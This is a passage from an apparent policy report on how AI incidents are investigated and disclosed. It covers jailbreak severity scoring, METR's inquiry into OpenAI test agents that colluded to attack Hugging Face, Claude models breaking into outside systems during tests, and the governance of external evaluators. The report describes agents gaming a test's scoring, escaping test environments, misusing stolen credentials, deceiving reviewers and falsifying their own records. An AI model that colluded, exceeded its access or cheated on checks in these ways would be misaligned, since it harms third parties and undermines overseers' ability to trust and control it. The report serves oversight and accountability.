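Software security has had a common severity score for years, and the June dispute showed why jailbreaks needed one. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

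- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

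Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, however easy the technique was to discover and use. If the same rewording let Fable 5 find difficult flaws that otherwise only Mythos could find, the rating could be much higher. The scale would therefore not have ended the argument in June, but with it both sides would have known to test the technique on harder flaws, using several models, to see whether Fable 5 did better than the others.

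Measuring capability gain against what is already available makes a jailbreak look harmless if another company has already released a model with the same ability and weak safeguards. This is reasonable for judging how much danger one more jailbreak adds, but it could let the overall danger grow without any single jailbreak being rated severe.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed different criteria four days before the controls ended. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would rate a jailbreak by how universal it is, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how widely the technique could spread, and its "depth". Depth is whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately, though it matters a great deal for cyberattacks that take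 many steps. CNAS notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the method to agents' work within days.

A published scale also leaves open who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in August that developers still graded reports about their own models and had reasons to understate the severity. They want an independent expert to hear appeals, and they want statistics published on how often company leaders overrule that expert. They praised Anthropic's new reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but lets anyone report without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected developers. Anthropic had no equally open channel for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons.

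Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a shared severity framework was only beginning to emerge at that point. Anthropic's draft framework does not bind governments, so officials could still order a model offline without first scoring the jailbreak's severity.

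## METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

As far as anyone has reported, no neutral laboratory repeated Amazon's tests before the US government acted on them in June 2026. In the next emergency, a month later, an AI company let in outside investigators while it was still working out what had happened. Most of the investigators came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

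### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It started tens of thousands of AI agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. After the first misbehaviour, OpenAI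 took at least a week to realise that the attackers were its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

### Three visits to OpenAI

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but made three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the evidence as they drafted.

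| Visit | Main evidence or purpose | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected | An explanation of how OpenAI had built the dataset |
| 5–6 August | Answers to that question, and further experiments | Transcripts of many agents that had used the message board |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | A small share of the agents' activity |

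Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That was a sensible way to find the attackers, but it left out most of the agents that did not take part, so nobody could use the set to estimate what share did. OpenAI found the later transcripts with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

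The extra visits also corrected a basic misunderstanding. Until the third one, the investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a phase in a large project. It was actually part of an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had given others hundreds of assignments. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the published account might have missed one of the main organisers.

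The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete the transcripts were, it tried to find the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, so the team thought they recorded a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

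That coverage is good for describing what most agents did but weaker for ruling out something rare. If one message in a hundred came from an agent outside the dataset, a random sample of 100 would contain no such message about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Some agents had also put false entries into their own records, and the team found clear signs of this in about 7 per cent of transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

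The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, who were still investigating the incident. OpenAI published its own report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication. Confirming its claims was not part of their job.

### The AI tools that did most of the reading

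Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person about 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed other agents. OpenAI gave the team free API credits (an API lets programs use a model directly), and the team used about $400,000 worth. At the team's request, OpenAI also raised the limit on the team's use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

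GPT-5.6 Sol did this work. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this caused problems. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

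The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked samples by hand, which was slow because a single message rarely made sense without its context and the AI tools had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some published findings are therefore more reliable than others. The number of messages comes from fairly simple counting, while claims about why agents joined the attack depend more on summaries and extracts that a related model chose.

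It might have been safer to have another company's model read the confidential transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to send them to that competitor or run the competitor's model on its own premises. A response network could avoid this choice by setting up a suitable model in advance on computers that no developer controls.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published a framework for investigating incidents like this one. It had reason to expect more of them, because in May its Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR non-public information for the report.

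According to The Decoder, the framework has two parts. Investigators first establish what the agents did, under what conditions and for what apparent reasons, including whether they deceived people or worked together. They then look for the root cause, which might be a particular stage of training, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner.

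Its inquiry at OpenAI was a narrow first one:

| What the framework asks for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since causes in training were out of scope |
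| Evidence on whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances | None; also out of scope |
| A judgment on the planned remedies | None; also out of scope |

OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for the first gap. After the incident, it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and stopped its own researchers from using it. This was good containment, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see what had set it off. Ezell and colleagues had listed access to the same model in the same environment among the things an investigator needs. Responders will often face this conflict between containment and investigation, and one way around it is to let a few people run the model on an isolated machine.

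The agreement allowed seven questions. Six had close counterparts in METR's framework: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The seventh question suited OpenAI, since faulting the test takes some of the blame off the model, but the answer was still useful. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks tried especially hard to find ways to cheat. Anyone running a similar test can check beforehand that its tasks are solvable.

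The limits on dates and topics hindered the investigation more. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July. Several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise more of its systems after 13 July. The team could mention these facts but not investigate them. One researcher remarked that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many did what other agents asked. This was probably the best lead on the root cause, but following it up was also out of scope.

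### Who controlled the published text

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It had a contractual right to redact other non-public information from their report. It let them publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. It also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether any important redactions were not described in the text. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important except where they noted it.

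OpenAI commented on more than confidential facts, and in response Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they say that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They were conscious that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls on drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims.

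Few investigators would admit in print that some of their wording is gentler than it might have been, and the admission deserves some credit. It also leaves readers in an awkward position, because they can't tell which wording was softened. They can probably trust the counts and the sequence of events more than the adjectives. WHO's leaders were in a similar position with governments during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

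The report still contained damaging findings, including that hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. It also differed from early accounts on the motive. The Decoder, reporting on OpenAI's disclosure in July, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution and were looking mainly for clues about the scoring. Protecting the solutions would therefore not stop an agent that is looking for ways to trick the scoring.

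### Independence and its critics

METR took no fee from OpenAI. The $400,000 in credits was more like access to a laboratory than a payment, since the team used them to read OpenAI's own data. The stronger worry is that next time OpenAI could choose another investigator, allow fewer questions, supply fewer credits or invite nobody. METR acknowledges on its home page that several of the largest developers have given it access and tokens, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering.

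*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent and has too few staff, and because a company can revoke any authority METR has over it. The claim about independence rests partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

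Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but all three points also apply to the work at OpenAI. The point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR could only ask for data and complain publicly if it did not get them, whereas a federal investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation. The comparison with accountants is also fair, but it would be hard to apply strictly in such a small field without excluding many of the people who understand the models.

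METR had another tie to the case. On 26 June it had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than three weeks later copies of Sol were among the agents attacking Hugging Face. Sol played a small part in the attack, and nothing suggests that this tie influenced the inquiry. But an organisation that tests models before release and investigates them afterwards will eventually have to ask whether its own test missed something. Someone else should then lead, or at least review, the investigation.

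METR argues that early, limited access is much better than none. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation, and Wijk and colleagues say that bringing in outsiders at that stage is very valuable and sets a strong precedent. The timing supports them, because the report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A full aviation investigation takes much longer.

Cotra (2026) also defended the work under her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it makes little sense to send in outsiders to certify a company's claims. Instead, she says, outsiders should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competing companies could then learn from one another's incidents, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could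 judge the investigators' work.

Cotra accepts that limited staff and the need to protect intellectual property make full openness impossible. Her team published its methods but not its prompts or code. Still, she thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the Hugging Face report is "about as good as mine". That seems too generous, because she had the full transcripts, more of the agents' exact words and the chance to question OpenAI's researchers. But her standard is a good one, because it lets readers test an investigator who has conflicts of interest by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

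### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had found three break-ins by Claude models in its own test records, each affecting a different organisation. The test environment belonged to an outside company and was mistakenly left connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to break out of it. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

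On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In both sets of tests the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the testers could measure its full abilities.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It now runs a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved and state plainly which targets are off limits. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the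 tests had ended.

Anthropic investigated causes further than METR had been able to at OpenAI. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the actual incidents, because Anthropic chose the environments, designed the simulations and had an interest in showing that its public models were better. Anthropic itself calls its explanation a hypothesis. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults in training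 environments as false alarms, a triage failure much like those in software security.

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it was planning an independent review by METR and would share more "in the coming weeks". The review doesn't seem to have been published, though METR may still be working on it. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, has no entry for it up to 5 November, and METR's home page did not feature it in early December. More than four months after the first disclosure, most of what the public knows about the three break-ins comes from Anthropic, whose models carried them out.

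### From a veto to employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to providing this access. The comparison is weak in one respect, which Gyges also noticed, because an AI company could remove its evaluators but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

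Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. It wants evaluators to be skilled at testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company.

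Anthropic hosted six METR employees and gave them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), emphasised that Anthropic could require them to remove some sensitive findings but could not veto publication. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

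Giving up the veto was a change from METR's earlier terms with Anthropic. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had written under those terms, covering part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

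The three sets of terms compare as follows:

| Work | Access | The company's power over the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI (26 August) | Six days on site, with data on request | Redaction of non-public information | Some training details and most verbatim extracts of reasoning |
| Review of misalignment risks, Anthropic (20 October) | One internal document | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
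| Assessment of research speed, Anthropic (5 November) | Eleven weeks inside the company | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed the least material when it had the most power to remove it, probably because reviewers who have read one document know few of a company's secrets, while people who spend eleven weeks inside the company learn many. METR seems to have agreed to terms that let it learn more than it can publish. Under principles it published in October, METR can disclose that a company has redacted material and whether any findings depend significantly on that material.

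### The redacted report of November

In its November assessment, METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because safety work may not keep up if each model helps to build the next one faster. The assessment did not concern an incident, but it is the best available test of how redaction works after deep access.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from METR worked on the Anthropic investigation from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens.

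METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

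A range that wide makes the rest of the evidence important, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

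The company's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace could help others do the same, and few people worried about that pace would want that. But the information is also commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell which concern led to a particular cut. The report falls well short of Cotra's standard, since outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on exactly the points where METR found more than one plausible interpretation.

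Deep access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

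The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. An outsider who had only the public report would have had little reason to suspect they had crossed it.

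Deep access could therefore help a great deal after an incident, when the company may also be less certain in private than it is in public. Redaction may be an even bigger problem then, because the root cause of an agent's misbehaviour probably lies in its training, and companies guard the details of training closely. OpenAI's redactions in August already included some of those details.

### People, money and security

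METR does not appear to be short of money. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, which it intends to spend on investigating incidents and several other projects. But the recent jobs inside companies that METR lists have been small. In March one employee spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitors its own agents. In October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks. Redwood also supplied a person for the Hugging Face inquiry, which suggests that few people are available for such work.

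Those few people may also be needed in several places at once. METR's team had been working at Anthropic for three days when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt returned to OpenAI on 15 August. METR was then working inside two direct competitors, and either could reasonably ask what information the investigators might carry to the other. To address this, METR puts barriers between staff who hold different companies' secrets. The barriers protect the companies but make it harder to move people to a new emergency, since someone who has just seen one developer's training methods may not be able to join an inquiry at another.

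Attackers also target investigators. METR (2026) described two security incidents it had that year. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a bug disabled the login check. Someone stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, 50% more than the whole Hugging Face inquiry used. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and its own tests regularly produced so much traffic that the extra use did not stand out.

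In May, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers were probing its systems and trying to trick its staff, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. It shut down nearly all its public services. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished test results, including some sensitive model output, through a faulty service. It took that service offline with the others but restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent researcher eventually found the problem and reported it privately, and METR paid a bounty.

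METR found no sign that the attackers had reached any sensitive data in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, validated the findings on the March theft. Calif is the same firm that later published its PHP2Shell attack by mistake, another sign that many organizations depend on the same few specialists. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and decided to recruit a full-time security engineer.

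METR rates internal incidents at AI companies among the most sensitive information it holds, along with details of how the companies design and train their models. An AI response network would gather the same kind of material from many developers, so one poorly secured server could expose all of them. Working on a company's premises, as the team did at OpenAI, reduces that risk because less data has to leave the building, but it also leaves the company in control of the investigators' access.

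## The Cryptography Incident Review Group of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on encryption, reporting results that one of its unreleased models had found. The papers were public in full, unlike most of the evidence behind METR's report earlier that month. On the same day the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of 21 outside cryptographers, published its judgment of how dangerous the results were. Several members had known about the results for two weeks. Nobody had been harmed, so by the OECD's definitions this was a hazard at most.

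### A faster attack that takes longer

Much of the internet relies on encryption such as RSA, which is secure as long as nobody has a practical way to split very large numbers into their prime factors. A large enough quantum computer could do it. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once one exists, so governments want to replace RSA early. NIST's standardised replacements include ML-KEM, for setting up encrypted connections, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

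Both rely on lattices. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes them as high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one. The lattices in the two standards have extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but also gives attackers more to exploit.

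Anthropic's main result is a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", which means that as the lattice grows, the number of steps rises much more slowly than it does for an exponential attack. But an attack whose cost rises slowly can still start from an enormous cost. The formulas in this table are invented to show how that works, with n as the size of the structured part:

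| n | Old attack: 2ⁿ steps | New attack: n to the power of 10 × log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |

In this example, the new attack is far faster when n is 4,096 but far slower when n is 256. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use an n of 256. Their designers make them stronger by adding more components of that size instead of making each one larger, so n would stay at 256.

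### What CIRG concluded

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states firmly that, against the two standards, the new attack currently needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. CIRG made this estimate with the help of AI models it did not name, but the margin is so wide that a trillionfold error would hardly matter.

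It was more cautious about the future. It thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but left open whether they would make the standards themselves any easier to break.

Its advice to users allowed for both:

- Keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.
- Choose the highest security level that each application can support.
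- Consider combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.
- Design systems so that their operators can replace a weakened scheme quickly.

CIRG also asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even less efficient ones.

One reassuring part of the assessment depends on Anthropic's word that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. Because the significance of a failed search depends on the effort behind it, CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much work they had put into each.

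Other specialists differed in emphasis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post published just before the papers, that if the result was correct, the problems behind the new standards "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys, though he too saw no imminent danger. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, called the result completely theoretical. He took it as a good sign, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), that AI companies had examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse. CIRG's advice to keep the standards and prepare alternatives makes sense on either view.

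### Who the reviewers were

CIRG states on its website that it reviews advances in codebreaking and advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience. Fourteen of its 21 members work at American universities, and the rest work in Europe, Singapore or industry. They serve in a personal capacity, so their opinion does not commit employers such as MIT or IBM.

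Otto (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that the group had published no rule for choosing its cases and had not said whether it had any formal authority. Its website at that time had no policy on funding, conflicts of interest or recusal (an expert's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict). The assessment published the next day included no declarations of interest and did not name the members Anthropic had briefed.

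A conflicts policy would have been useful in this case. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, one of the members, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he may have been judging an attack on his own work. Three other members list ties to the cryptography companies QEDIT and Duality Technologies and the venture capital firm a16z. A group that understood these lattices would be hard to assemble without people who had built things with them, and nothing suggests that such ties affected the verdict. The group urged NIST to prepare alternatives to the two standards, which someone trying to protect them would be unlikely to do. CIRG also named its members from the start, whereas WHO refused to name its influenza advisers in 2009.

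People were more curious about the group's connection to Anthropic. Steve Weis, a security engineer at the company, announced CIRG on X, then clarified that it was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment.

The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported in *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) that the group's membership closely matched the participants in a closed meeting at MIT on 17 November, the day after Anthropic shared its results. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, had noticed that the agenda once included a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, which was later renamed "Discussion". This suggests, but does not prove, that the group grew out of the company's briefing.

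The verdict could still be right with such an origin, and outsiders can check it against the published papers. But Anthropic chose which outsiders saw the results first, much as it had chosen Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's jailbreak report in June.

### The HAWK attack in July

Anthropic had released an earlier attack, on HAWK, without any review group. HAWK was a candidate for a future NIST signature standard, and nobody had deployed it. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find and exploit an overlooked symmetry in HAWK's lattice. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a practice target for codebreakers, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

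Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 28 July it released the results and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list. The security news site The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's code should take less than four hours on a 96-core server. After recovering the key, the code signs a message with it to show that the attack worked.

The Hacker News at first found no replies on the public list and no independent reproduction of the attack. Later on 29 July, the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK because the obvious repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who later joined CIRG, discussed the results that day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026).

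The public forum was probably only partly responsible for this quick outcome. The designers had known about the attack for at least four weeks, longer than CIRG's members had with the lattice results. Anthropic had also thanked the designers for helping to verify the attack.

The two attacks also needed different kinds of checking. Anyone with a large server could run the attack on HAWK-256. The lattice attack needs a quantum computer that does not exist and more steps than any machine could take, so somebody had to work out on paper how much computation it would need. A computer-checked proof does not settle that question, as Mallory Knodel points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026).

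Anthropic had already learned how slow such work can be for non-specialists. In July it also released an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model found the attack in a week, but two of the company's researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A closed group of specialists who could estimate the resources an attack would need within two weeks was therefore worth having. An open forum might have reached the same answer, but probably not by the day the papers appeared.

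### Two weeks of secrecy

The secret held for nine days. On 25 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had at least one "bombshell" in codebreaking. Two days later he added that a forthcoming theoretical result did not threaten any existing system, but that he had heard countless rumours of other results, some of which would be an imminent threat if true. Vague posts by employees added to the speculation, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*.

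Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) recounts how the story, as it spread, became a claim that AI had learned to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. This version no longer mentioned lattices. The Guardian covered the rumours on 28 November, as did Axios in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). That day the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told its customers that it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. Elon Musk wrote on 30 November that several people had told him the RSA story.

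CIRG's website appeared on 29 November, amid the speculation, with a link labelled "Forthcoming statement". Knodel, who admires the group, finds it ironic that a body meant to give measured guidance fuelled the speculation just by announcing itself. Knodel would have liked everyone to wait for the disclosure, but that was a lot to expect once people knew that 21 leading cryptographers were about to make a statement.

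The last of the secrecy failed after Charles Hoskinson, one of what Aaronson calls "the many cryptographers briefed", posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text that normally can't be turned back into the text, so Hoskinson could later prove that he had known the title. Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same code. Hoskinson is not on CIRG's list of members, so people outside the group also knew.

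Aaronson asked why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. He was right about the final few days. An embargo on a software flaw gives developers time to write a patch, but there was nothing to patch in this case, and no attacker could have used the result. The first nine days are easier to defend, because the reviewers needed time to work out how much computation the attack would take. If the papers had come out on 16 November without that estimate, people would have read that AI had undermined the encryption meant to replace RSA, and few could have judged how much it mattered. Anthropic could have kept the review and still planned to publish at once if word got out.

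Publishing sooner would not have stopped every rumour, because some had a basis in fact. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and did not mention CIRG.

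NIST responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their move to those standards (NIST, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) that the response appeared to cover only the published lattice work. CIRG was quicker and much more informative than NIST on the lattice work, though only NIST can change the standards.

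The undisclosed weaknesses fit CIRG's stated purpose much better than the lattice papers did. They concern encryption already in use, and someone has to decide what to tell its users and when. But Soghoian observed that academic cryptographers had largely kept quiet about the weaknesses and, as he understood it, those who knew the details had to keep them secret. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. CIRG would be an obvious choice for that role, provided it first publishes rules on conflicts of interest and on who may see confidential information.

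## Reporting laws and the US government's incident practices

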